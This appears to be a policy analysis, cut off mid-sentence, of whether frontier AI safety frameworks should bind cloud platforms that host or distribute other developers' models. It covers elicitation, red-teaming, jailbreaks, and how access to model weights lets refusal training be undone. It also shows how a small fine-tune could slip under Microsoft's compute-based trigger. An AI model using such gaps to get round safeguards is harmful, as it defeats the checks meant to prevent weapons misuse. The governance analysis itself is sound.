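# Whether capability-threshold safety frameworks fit platforms that distribute AI models but do not train them

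## How threshold frameworks work and how platforms distribute models

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a company that trains advanced AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies deal with severe harms, especially biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. Most are based on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the company must either apply safeguards or halt. Here, a threshold framework means a policy of this kind, and a threshold test means an evaluation meant to determine whether a model has crossed one of the levels.

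Many customers get AI models through a distributor and never deal with the developer that trained them. A distributor makes available models it did not train, either by running them for customers or by offering their files for download. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest cloud companies or "hyperscalers", distribute other companies' models and also train their own. People disagree about whether hyperscalers should run threshold tests on the models they only distribute. Some would leave the tests to developers, some would have the hyperscalers repeat them, and others would give distributors a different kind of framework. The answer depends on what a threshold framework requires of the company that applies it and how much of a model a distributor controls.

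### The if-then logic

The frameworks use conditional reasoning. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky published by the Carnegie Endowment, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the company delays deployment or development until they are. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Those who expect dangerous models soon expect the mitigations to be required soon, while those who think such models will never arrive expect to pay for little more than testing.

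This example follows the steps of the primer's worked example, using an invented model, Heron, and made-up scores. Heron's developer first identifies the danger that a person with no relevant expertise could build a biological weapon by using the model in place of an expert adviser. The developer then sets the threshold at the point where a malicious actor with Heron's advice would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

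Nobody can test for this directly. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices a laboratory and Heron, give a control group only the laboratory, and compare how often each succeeded. Developers use approximations instead. Some are realistic but expensive, such as laboratory tasks that substitute a harmless organism for a dangerous one. Most are cheap sets of chemistry and biology questions, which are easier than the task that matters. A model that cannot answer them is unlikely to be able to guide anyone through the work, so a low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability than a high score is that it has it.

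On the first run Heron answers 30 per cent of the questions correctly, largely because it declines the rest. That score is a poor guide to its ability, so the testers turn to elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to draw out the most a model can do. They take a copy of Heron that has had no refusal training, fine-tune it (train it further on a narrow body of material), connect it to a search engine and try many prompts. The score rises to 75 per cent. They also check whether the score overstates Heron's ability, since a model may have memorised test questions that were in its training data. People who can search that data are best placed to find out. The developer had set its trigger score at 60 per cent, below what it thinks a competent adviser would need, to leave a buffer. It now treats Heron as having crossed the threshold.

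Heron's developer then adds safeguards, which are measures that keep people from using a dangerous capability. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters prompts and answers, monitors accounts, and tightens security around the weights, the files of trained parameters that make up the model. It then tests Heron again, using a red team, a group whose job is to attack the product. The team looks for jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should block, and finds one within two days. The developer fixes the gap, a second team finds no jailbreak, and Heron goes on sale. If the second team had found one, the developer would have had to hold the model back. Under the primer's version of the commitment, it should not even store Heron where a terrorist group could plausibly steal the weights.

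The threshold test measures how much the model can do when skilled people try their hardest, using a modified copy and some knowledge of the training data. The red-team exercise tests the product, and an outsider can start it with ordinary customer access. A distributor may therefore be well placed to red-team the product but not to measure the model's capabilities.

Real thresholds are looser than Heron's and differ between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the outcome, and a model meets it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The same model can meet OpenAI's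 threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic postponed deciding on a cyber threshold, then dropped the category in version 3.0 of its policy. A cloud company that sells models from several developers therefore sells models that have met different standards.

### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

According to its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of capability-threshold frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

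Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the practice became an international pledge. Britain and South Korea announced the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, voluntarily promised to each publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The text, as archived by AGORA (2024), a collection of AI policy documents, opens with an undertaking to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly", followed by eight commitments. The signatories will assess the risks of their models across the life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They will set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how they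 will keep risks below them. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The other commitments cover better methods, internal accountability, public transparency and the role of outsiders.

It is unclear whether this covers a model that a signatory only hosts. The opening undertaking, the commitment on risk assessment and the commitment on what to do when a model reaches a threshold all refer to "their" models or systems. Some duties, such as assessment during training, make sense only for a developer. "Developing and deploying" also reads most naturally as two stages in the life of one company's product. On the other hand, the definition of frontier AI depends only on a model's ability, not on who trained it. The promise to halt uses the phrase "develop or deploy" and refers to "a model or system", without "their". A cloud company that puts another firm's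 model behind its own filters has also arguably made a "system" of its own.

The narrow reading, that the halt covers only a signatory's own models, is the better one. The halt clause omits "their", but it ends a commitment that begins with "their model or system", and one missing pronoun is weak evidence of a wider duty. Still, nothing in the text prevents a signatory from counting models it hosts. Amazon's framework is similarly narrow, referring to "an Amazon frontier model". California's Senate Bill 53 is more explicit, applying its framework duty to large frontier developers and their own frontier models.

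Companies published most of the promised frameworks just in time for the French summit. According to the dates in Zhu (2026), *Silent Revision*, five companies had a framework at the end of 2024 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver), and seven more published theirs in February 2025 (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI). Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026, although the number of signatories had grown to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from late 2025, included six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Hugging Face, the best-known repository of downloadable models, is not one of the twenty signatories.

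The twelve documents share a label, but their contents vary. In the December 2025 edition of its survey, METR found safeguards for deployment in all twelve and security for model weights in eleven. Capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment each appear in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to full elicitation in seven. Seven companies' documents include every step of Heron's path, from threshold through elicitation to a possible halt on release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. All three hyperscalers have therefore accepted the whole approach, at least for models they train.

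Two of the seven have since weakened their commitment to halt. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities ran ahead of the company's security. Zhu found that version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with a narrower commitment to delay as needed if Anthropic is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In April 2026, Meta changed the consequence of a "high" risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Across twelve pairs of successive versions, Zhu classed three-quarters of the changes as weakening or removing a commitment. The exact share is somewhat uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding and no human other than Zhu checked it independently, but the Anthropic and Meta changes are plain in the companies' own wording. Distributors that rely on a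 developer's framework therefore face the risk that the developer will change it.

### Four ways a model reaches customers

A model's score on a threshold test does not depend on where the model is sold. The risk does. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

E(H) = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. The part that AI adds is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. They then multiply the AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor, s, which depends on how the model is released. For a public API, an interface through which anyone's software can send requests to a model that the seller runs, s equals 1. Restricting access to vetted users brings it below 1. Releasing the weights can push it above 1, because anyone can then copy the model, fine-tune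 it and remove its safety layers. The numerical values are illustrative assumptions so far, and the evidence behind the exposure factor is the weakest part of the model. But the direction is hard to dispute, and it makes the route to the customer part of the risk.

In **partner hosting**, a cloud company runs a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not release, under an agreement with that developer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 this way through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* describes a separate deployment account for each developer, which AWS keeps within its own cloud and the developer cannot enter. AWS therefore holds the weights, but whether it may open the files, modify them or run a copy without refusal training depends on its contract with the developer.

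The developer still has considerable influence. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* warns customers that the model comes with classifiers that block some requests about cybersecurity and biology. When its successor, Fable 5.1, went on sale, AWS (2026) noted that Anthropic's additional rules on data retention, safety review and access apply on every platform that offers the model. The cloud company carries out part of the developer's policy. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic's requirements are the reason AWS stores prompts to the Fable models for up to 30 days and may review them, but Anthropic does not receive the prompts.

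AWS itself also offers customers configurable content safeguards, and under its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* it may suspend a customer's access to any model for breaking the rules or failing to answer questions. Microsoft has similar arrangements. Its terms for Foundry, its model platform, make customers of xAI's Grok models subject to xAI's use policy and give xAI the right to enforce it. The terms for certain Mistral models forbid customers from doing vulnerability or penetration testing, which limits what an outsider can learn by attacking the product.

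Anthropic recognized early that a partner's platform could be a weak point. In version 2.2 of its policy, which METR quotes, it committed to documenting how its models would meet its safeguard criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

**Developer-run service.** The developer can also operate its own service on the cloud company's machines. The cloud company then acts more as a host than as a seller of the model. When Claude Fable 5 came out, AWS (2026) gave customers a choice between Bedrock and a product called Claude Platform on AWS. According to AI Radar, a digest of AWS announcements, AWS operates Bedrock and Anthropic operates Claude Platform. Two customers can therefore use the same model through the same cloud while different companies are in charge of their requests.

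**Open-weight hosting.** Anyone, including a cloud company, can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. In February 2026, AWS added six open-weight models to Bedrock, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) describes them as running on Mantle, the company's own engine. AWS says Mantle gives its operators no technical means of accessing customer data. A cloud company has more freedom with an open-weight model than with a partner's model, but gets less help from the developer.

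Some developers attach conditions through a licence. Microsoft passes on Meta's ban on using Llama models for biological or chemical weapons, which Meta may enforce. Customers may also alter the model. AWS has a permission setting for importing a model with custom weights, so a cloud company may run a version that neither it nor the original developer has tested.

**Download.** Repositories such as Hugging Face let users download a model's files. Users then decide where the model runs and what other software it runs with. The Carnegie Endowment primer notes that anyone with access to the weights may be able to undo refusal training, so even a jailbreak-proof model would lose its protection. METR likewise says of the frameworks in general that deployment safeguards work only while the developer securely holds the weights.

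| | Partner hosting | Developer-run service | Open-weight hosting | Download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The cloud company, in accounts the developer cannot enter (Bedrock); the developer has its own copy | The developer, on the cloud company's machines | The cloud company, the developer and anyone who has downloaded them | The repository, the developer and every downloader |
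| Who knows the training history | The developer | The developer | The developer; others know what it has published | The developer; others know what it has published |
| Who sees prompts | The cloud company's systems, and its staff where the developer requires review; on Bedrock, not the developer | The developer | The cloud company's systems, often without storing them; not the developer | Whoever runs the copy |
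| Who can change the model | The developer; customers where the service allows fine-tuning | The developer | The cloud company and customers, within the licence | Every downloader |
| Who can add filters | The developer, the cloud company and the customer | The developer and the customer | The cloud company and the customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can end access | The cloud company; the developer, as far as its contract allows | The developer; the cloud company by ending the hosting | The cloud company, for its own customers only | The repository, for new downloads only |

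The columns on partner hosting and open-weight hosting draw mainly on AWS's and Microsoft's documents. Most entries for a developer-run service follow from the developer operating it, and most entries for downloads follow from what people can do once they have the files.

In every column, the developer keeps the training history, which matters for threshold tests because testers have to rule out memorisation, as Heron's did. Having the weights does not solve this problem, because they contain no readable record of the training data. Filters and access vary far more between columns. A cloud company can cut off a customer in the middle of an attack, whether the model is a partner's or an open-weight one, but a customer using an open-weight model can download the same files and carry on elsewhere. A repository that removes a model stops only new downloads from its own site. If it also runs models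 on its own servers, it has the same powers over that service's customers as a cloud company.

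## Which models the cloud companies' frameworks cover

A cloud company's control over a model depends on how the model reaches customers, but neither Microsoft's nor Amazon's safety framework sets separate duties for models the company trains and models it sells for others. Amazon's framework covers only models that Amazon developed. Microsoft's is harder to interpret because its scope depends partly on outside laws and partly on a formula about computing power, and a phrase in an appendix seems to narrow both.

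### Microsoft's assessment, step by step

Under the February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company screens models with inexpensive tests and then examines the strongest ones closely. If Microsoft had trained Heron, the invented model from the previous section, it would first run a "leading indicator assessment", a set of benchmarks for six general abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long inputs, spatial understanding, autonomous planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. None of these is dangerous in itself, but Microsoft treats them as precursors because it assumes that a model with dangerous abilities will also stand out on general ones.

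Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 per cent, since easier tests would no longer distinguish between strong models. It runs the screen during pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data), when pre-training ends, after post-training (the later stage that shapes the model's behaviour) and before deployment. It repeats the screen at least every six months after that, because new tools and further training can make a released model more capable.

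If Heron shows "frontier capabilities", it gets a deeper assessment. The 2026 text does not define that term. The first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), defined it as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. Under that definition, a model that only equalled the best one on the market would have avoided the deeper assessment, however dangerous the best one was. Dropping the definition removed this weakness but left Microsoft to decide what counts as a frontier capability.

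In the deeper assessment, Microsoft tests for the dangerous abilities themselves. Its staff use the same kinds of elicitation as in the earlier example, including fine-tuning, with resources scaled to those of the attackers they expect. They may also consider how much Heron adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including open-weight models. Depending on the risk, outside experts may test Heron through an API or only review Microsoft's tests.

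Microsoft then rates Heron low, medium, high or critical for each ability. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Heron would rate high if it gave meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education in developing and delivering a known weapon, or to an expert in developing and delivering a new one. It would rate critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person. Microsoft has similar scales for cyberattacks and for advanced autonomy, which includes automating AI research. In 2026 it added the risks of loss of control and harmful manipulation, but has not yet set levels for either.

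Microsoft may deploy Heron with ordinary safeguards if it is rated low or medium. If Heron is rated high or critical, Microsoft must add safety and security measures and evaluate it again, and may deploy it only once the rating falls to medium or low. The measures include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for abuse and releasing it first to trusted users. If they do not reduce the risk enough, Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment.

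The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy a model. They receive the risk ratings from before and after mitigation, with a recommendation that must state that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release.

Some of this would work just as well if another company had trained Heron and Microsoft only sold it. Microsoft's executives could weigh the benefits and risks of a partner's model, and its staff could monitor how customers used it. But a partner would normally hand over a finished model, and by then it would be too late for three of the four rounds of screening before release. Microsoft would also need the partner's permission to fine-tune the model for elicitation, and it could not pause another company's development.

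### Whether Microsoft's framework covers hosted models

Microsoft says it will run the screen in two circumstances. It will screen any model "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", such as the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. It will also screen any first-party model (its own) or third-party model (someone else's) that it substantially fine-tunes.

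The legal trigger can be read in two ways. Microsoft sells xAI's Grok models through Foundry, and a Grok model may well fall under one of these laws because xAI has duties under it. Microsoft would then have to screen that model too if the trigger is read literally, but not if it covers only models for which the law gives Microsoft itself a duty.

The laws support the narrower reading, since each requires the company behind the model to have a framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the California legislature's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, describes a duty on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (the individual arithmetic steps of training) and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Their frameworks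 must cover their own frontier models. The bill defines "deploy" to include making a model available to a third party for use, which describes what Foundry and Bedrock do, but selling another company's model does not make the seller a frontier developer.

New York's RAISE Act also places its duty on large developers of frontier models. In Europe, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" agree to adopt a framework if they sign the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to carry such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A cloud company that resells an unchanged model under the developer's name would not normally count as a provider.

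Microsoft's change log for 2026 lists "aligning" the framework's scope with that of the regulations. If the scope follows the regulations, and the regulations put the duty on developers, the legal trigger covers the models that Microsoft develops. Other wording in the framework fits this reading. The screening section opens by referring to "Microsoft's most advanced models", and the passages on loss of control and harmful manipulation in an appendix describe the framework as one that "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft".

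The fine-tuning trigger is further evidence that third-party models are otherwise out of scope. If selling a third-party frontier model were enough to require an assessment, Microsoft would have little need for a separate rule about fine-tuning one, though the rule would still catch some smaller models that the laws do not reach.

Some evidence supports the broader reading. The phrase "first party" appears only in the passages on the two newest risks, and taken literally it conflicts with the rule on fine-tuning third-party models. Microsoft also says it screens selectively because of the wide range of models it develops, uses and deploys. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure to the OECD, presents the framework in the context of "the development and deployment of highly capable AI models".

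This evidence is weaker, because "development and deployment" is no more conclusive here than in the Seoul commitments, and the conflict over fine-tuning disappears if heavy fine-tuning makes the result a Microsoft model. The framework is therefore better read as covering models Microsoft trains or substantially retrains, and as not requiring it to assess partner models it sells unchanged. Microsoft could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to its scope clause.

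The February 2025 version applied more readily to hosted models. In it, Microsoft promised to screen any model that its teams were "optimizing for frontier capabilities" or that it "otherwise expects may have frontier capabilities", as well as any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations. These criteria did not depend on who trained the model, and a company about to sell another developer's leading model could hardly claim not to expect frontier capabilities. The same version also referred to "Microsoft's most advanced models", so it could be read as covering only Microsoft's own models, but that reading had less support then.

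The revision thus had opposite effects on different models. A Microsoft model covered by the AI Act can now qualify for screening with a tenth of the compute that the 2025 rule specified, because the EU's presumption begins at 10^25 operations. For partner models, Microsoft replaced a capability test with one based on legal responsibility. It also mentioned third-party models in the scope rules for the first time, but only those it fine-tunes heavily.

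### The one-third compute rule

Microsoft counts fine-tuning as substantial when it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the base model, the model as it was before fine-tuning. In symbols, if C is the compute used to train the base model and F the compute used to fine-tune it, Microsoft runs the screen when

F > C / 3

Developers often keep C secret. When Microsoft does not know C for a third-party frontier model, it uses 10^25 operations instead, which puts the trigger at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

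Suppose Microsoft fine-tunes a partner's model using 5 × 10^24 operations. If Microsoft does not know the base model's compute, the fine-tuning passes the trigger and Microsoft must run the screen. If the partner then discloses that training took 6 × 10^25 operations, the trigger rises to 2 × 10^25 and the fine-tuning falls well below it, although neither the model nor the work done on it has changed.

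| What Microsoft does | Base model's compute | Trigger | Does Microsoft run the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes with 5 × 10^24 operations | Unknown | About 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tunes with 5 × 10^24 operations | Known to be 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| Fine-tunes with 5 × 10^24 operations | Known to be 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Hosts the model unchanged | Known or unknown | Any of the above | No, because F is zero |

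A low default is a sensible precaution, but it means that Microsoft can become exempt from an assessment by learning more about a very large model. The rule is also most lenient for the largest models. For a base model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, Microsoft could use up to 10^26 operations on fine-tuning without reaching the trigger, which equals California's threshold for an entire frontier model.

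The one-third fraction comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which use the same test, including a default for unknown compute, to decide when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. The test is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for a model that two companies have trained, but it doesn't detect danger well because the compute used in fine-tuning is a poor indicator of how much the fine-tuning affects safeguards.

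A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model learns from. By that estimate, fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on one billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than one five-thousandth of even the default trigger. Microsoft would have to train the model on more than five trillion tokens to reach the trigger. Undoing refusal training can take far less training than that, so a change that removed a model's main safeguard could easily fall outside the rule.

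The rule also applies only when Microsoft does the fine-tuning. A customer who adapts a partner's model through Foundry does not trigger it, however much compute the customer uses. The framework does list letting people fine-tune a deployed model as an example of a change in risk that calls for another deep assessment, but that provision covers only models already in scope. Microsoft would therefore reassess its own model before opening it to fine-tuning, but it has not committed to do the same for a partner's model on the same platform.

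### Amazon's narrower scope and broader safeguards

In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon promises not to deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" that exceed its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The sections on thresholds, mitigations and governance are also limited to models Amazon develops. The framework has no rule for third-party models, even those that Amazon fine-tunes.

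Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company as "both a developer and deployer of AI", but focuses on Nova, the family of models that Amazon trains, and explains how Amazon's framework applies to them. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues at Amazon, reports an evaluation of one of these models under the framework. Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V3.2 are available on Bedrock alongside Nova, but the framework's commitments do not cover them.

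The omission matters more for models whose developers have no threshold framework of their own. Fable 5's developer has one, so leaving the model out of Amazon's framework means that one company assesses it under a published policy instead of two. The DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models on Bedrock may not be covered by any such policy, since none of their developers is among the twelve companies that METR lists as having published one.

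Amazon's thresholds also differ from Microsoft's, with one level for each of three risks. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. It reaches the AI research threshold if it could fully automate research on frontier models that pose severe risks. It reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. That is closer to Microsoft's critical rating than to its high rating, which a model can reach by giving meaningful help to someone with scientific training. If both companies did assess the same partner model, Microsoft could therefore rate it high while Amazon found it below the threshold.

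Amazon tests capabilities and safeguards separately. A "maximal capability evaluation" is meant to find the outer limit of what a model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" checks whether the protections work. These correspond to the threshold test and the red-team exercise in the Heron example. Because the tests are separate, a distributor could adopt the safeguards evaluation for partner models without promising to repeat the capability evaluation. Amazon currently promises these evaluations only for its own models, and its senior leaders review the results before deciding whether to launch.

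Some of the safeguards in the framework require control over training, while others would work for a hosted model. Amazon gives five examples of safety measures:

- **Training data safeguards** remove material that could lead to unsafe behaviour. Only the developer can do this for the original training run, since a distributor receives a model that has already learned from the data.
- **Alignment training** uses examples and human feedback to shape how a model behaves. A distributor could add more to an open-weight model, if the licence allows it, but would need the developer's agreement to retrain a partner's closed model.
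- **Fine-tuning safeguards**, as Amazon describes them, consist of training a model so that customers cannot easily undo its safety training. This too is work for the developer. A distributor could screen customers' fine-tuning data or refuse to offer fine-tuning, but those are different measures.
- **Harmful content guardrails** check prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the customer, and then block or modify them. Whoever runs the service can add these to any model.
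- **Incident response** means handling reports of safety problems, including jailbreaks. A distributor can change its filters or suspend an account, but a fix inside the model may have to come from the developer.

A distributor could therefore apply two of the five, although it could handle only part of incident response. It could apply a larger share of the safety measures that Microsoft gives as examples. Refusal training is mostly up to the developer, but a distributor could give customers guidance on a model's risks, monitor its use and release it to trusted users first. For hosted models, each company would only need to commit to using existing safeguards.

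Many of the protections for Amazon's own Nova models also cover partners' weights stored on AWS. An appendix to the framework describes hardware, encryption and staff access controls used across AWS, and teams that block or remove abusive users anywhere on its cloud. But Amazon's commitment to tighten security when a model crosses a capability threshold covers only its own models. Any equivalent duty for a partner's model would have to come from the contract or another policy.

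Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year and update it as necessary. Its November 2025 report to the OECD still linked to the original February 2025 text, and no later version appears to be public. Amazon may have kept its promise, since a review can end without changes, but the public text is older than several of the models that now raise the question of coverage, including Fable 5.

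### Google, NVIDIA and G42

Google's framework also comes from the part of the business that trains models, Google DeepMind, and covers the models that Google builds. METR's list has no separate entry for Google Cloud, the division that sells other companies' models.

NVIDIA and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, are also on METR's list. NVIDIA is best known for chips, but it also trains models and distributes other developers' models to its customers. METR's inclusion of NVIDIA's policy in a survey of developers' frameworks suggests that outsiders see it as a developer's policy, but this is much weaker evidence about whether it covers hosted models than an explicit scope clause like Amazon's.

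In its public summary, G42 says that the framework ensures "its frontier AI models are developed and deployed safely". "Its" could include a model that G42 offers for someone else, but more naturally means one that G42 has made. The summary also refers more broadly to the development, deployment and management of advanced AI. This ambiguity is similar to the one in Microsoft's framework, but there is less text to resolve it.

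G42's safeguards would transfer to distributors more easily than the scope of its framework. The company has four levels of deployment measures, which become stricter as a model's risk rises. The second level consists of real-time monitoring, prompt filtering and the detection of unusual behaviour, which a distributor can do while running a model. The third adds red-teaming, adversarial testing and phased release. But G42 assigns the level according to the model's risk, so a distributor would have no basis for choosing one unless it measured the hosted model's risk itself or relied on the developer's result.

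### The White House accord

In September 2026, the US government obtained new voluntary commitments that, like the frameworks, leave out much of the distribution business. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump fairly described it as "morally binding", since it has no penalties and originally had no timetable.

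Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, according to Stan's (2026) *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it. Neither company seems to have joined since. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* named the same group of signatories at a December meeting with the administration's AI task force, except that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had taken its place.

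At that meeting, the six companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Google is therefore the only one of the three hyperscalers with these deadlines. Anthropic, which trained Claude, agreed to hire an outside auditor, but Amazon, which runs Claude for Bedrock customers, made no such commitment under the accord.

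## The case for leaving threshold tests to developers

There is a good case for leaving partner models out of the cloud companies' frameworks. A model's developer can test it more thoroughly than a distributor can and has more ways to respond to a bad result. Repeating the tests would take up the time of scarce experts and give more people access to dangerous versions of the model. The cloud companies that would repeat them also often invest in the developer and compete with it. Some of these arguments count against any threshold testing by distributors, while others count only against a veto, the power to keep a model off a platform because of the distributor's own test.

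### What developers know and control

Suppose a cloud company that sells Heron, the invented model from the first section, wants to check whether the model has crossed the threshold for biological weapons. With ordinary customer access, the company's testers would probably get a score close to the developer's first result of 30 per cent, well below the trigger of 60 per cent, and wrongly clear the model. The developer reached 75 per cent only with a copy that had no refusal training. The company would have to ask the developer for that copy, or for permission to make one.

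The distributor could also raise a false alarm. Suppose 40 of the test's 100 questions were in Heron's training data, and Heron answered all 40 from memory. Its other 35 correct answers would then come from the 60 new questions, a score of 58 per cent, just under the trigger. The developer could find the overlap by searching the training data, but a distributor that couldn't search it would see only the overall score of 75 per cent.

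The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave similar reasons for concentrating on developers in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of voluntary guidelines. NIST wrote that initial developers know the most about a model's design, development and baseline capabilities, can reduce risks early enough to affect every later use, and control how the model first becomes available.

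Much of the draft's advice depends on the developer's early involvement. Developers should identify likely attackers and harms before training starts, then test the model during and after training. If Heron crosses a threshold halfway through training, its developer can tighten security or stop before there is a finished model to steal. A cloud company usually receives the model after the risk of theft has begun.

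The developer also has more remedies. It can retrain the model or delay the release everywhere, while a cloud company that declines to sell Heron only prevents sales through its own platform.

In its draft, NIST said that developers may share responsibility with companies further down the supply chain, and it gave independent evaluators a role in testing that complements the developer's. But its suggestions for cloud providers and hosting platforms cover security, terms of service and monitoring, not capability tests. The draft therefore supports keeping threshold tests off a distributor's list of duties.

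The 2025 draft is better treated as a good argument than as US policy, because NIST seems never to have finished it. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and a year later the agency's web page, *Guidelines* (2024), still listed it as a second public draft. In an overview of its AI work that month, NIST (2026) covered three later documents in the same series but didn't mention this one. The unit that wrote it, then the US AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST says one of the later documents, a draft on automated benchmark tests, is for deployers and outside evaluators as well as developers, but that draft covers how to test, not who must do the testing.

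### What trade bodies have asked for

BSA (2024), a trade body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, offers the clearest industry support for this division of labour. Commenting on NIST's first draft, BSA asked the agency to recognise that developers can assess dangerous capabilities internally and that in-house red teams are reliable. In its own best practices, BSA asks little of a company that only makes someone else's model available to customers, beyond passing on the developer's information and stating that it has not changed the model.

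BSA's best practices give distributors no part in threshold tests, though BSA did not directly discuss tests by distributors. Microsoft does not necessarily share this view, and neither Amazon nor Google was on BSA's list of members. Developers such as OpenAI also have an interest in keeping tests in-house.

Other trade bodies thought NIST was asking too much of developers. In *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association wanted guidance for the whole supply chain, partly because the risk of misuse depends heavily on who uses a model and how. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained of "unrealistic responsibilities" for developers. NIST then added material for other companies, but wrote in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that developers "remain the main audience". Neither trade body asked cloud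 companies to repeat threshold tests, and their complaint is compatible with leaving those tests to developers and giving distributors other duties.

### One company responsible

When two companies test the same model, each has a reason to test less. Heron's developer might cut short its search for jailbreaks because the cloud company will run its own, and the cloud company might rely on the developer's capability score. If someone then uses Heron in an attack, each can blame the other's tests. If only one company is responsible, regulators and customers know whose result to question. The laws in California, New York and the EU already place the main duty on the developer.

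Companies testing the same model could also reach different verdicts. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, might disagree because they set different thresholds for biological risk. BSA pointed out that even companies using the same red-teaming techniques may apply them differently, which makes their results hard to compare. A developer might respond by building safeguards that satisfy the strictest cloud company, or by launching first with the most lenient one.

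This argument is weaker than the one from information. If only the developer tests, nobody else can catch its mistakes. One company can also remain responsible for a decision while another checks its work. A company's directors, for example, remain responsible for its accounts even though an outside auditor examines them.

### The cost of repetition

Suppose developers have ten frontier models on the market and test each one twice a year, which makes 20 rounds of testing. If three cloud companies sell all ten and repeat every round, they add 60 more, for a total of 80. In general, m models tested t times a year by their developers and again by d distributors need

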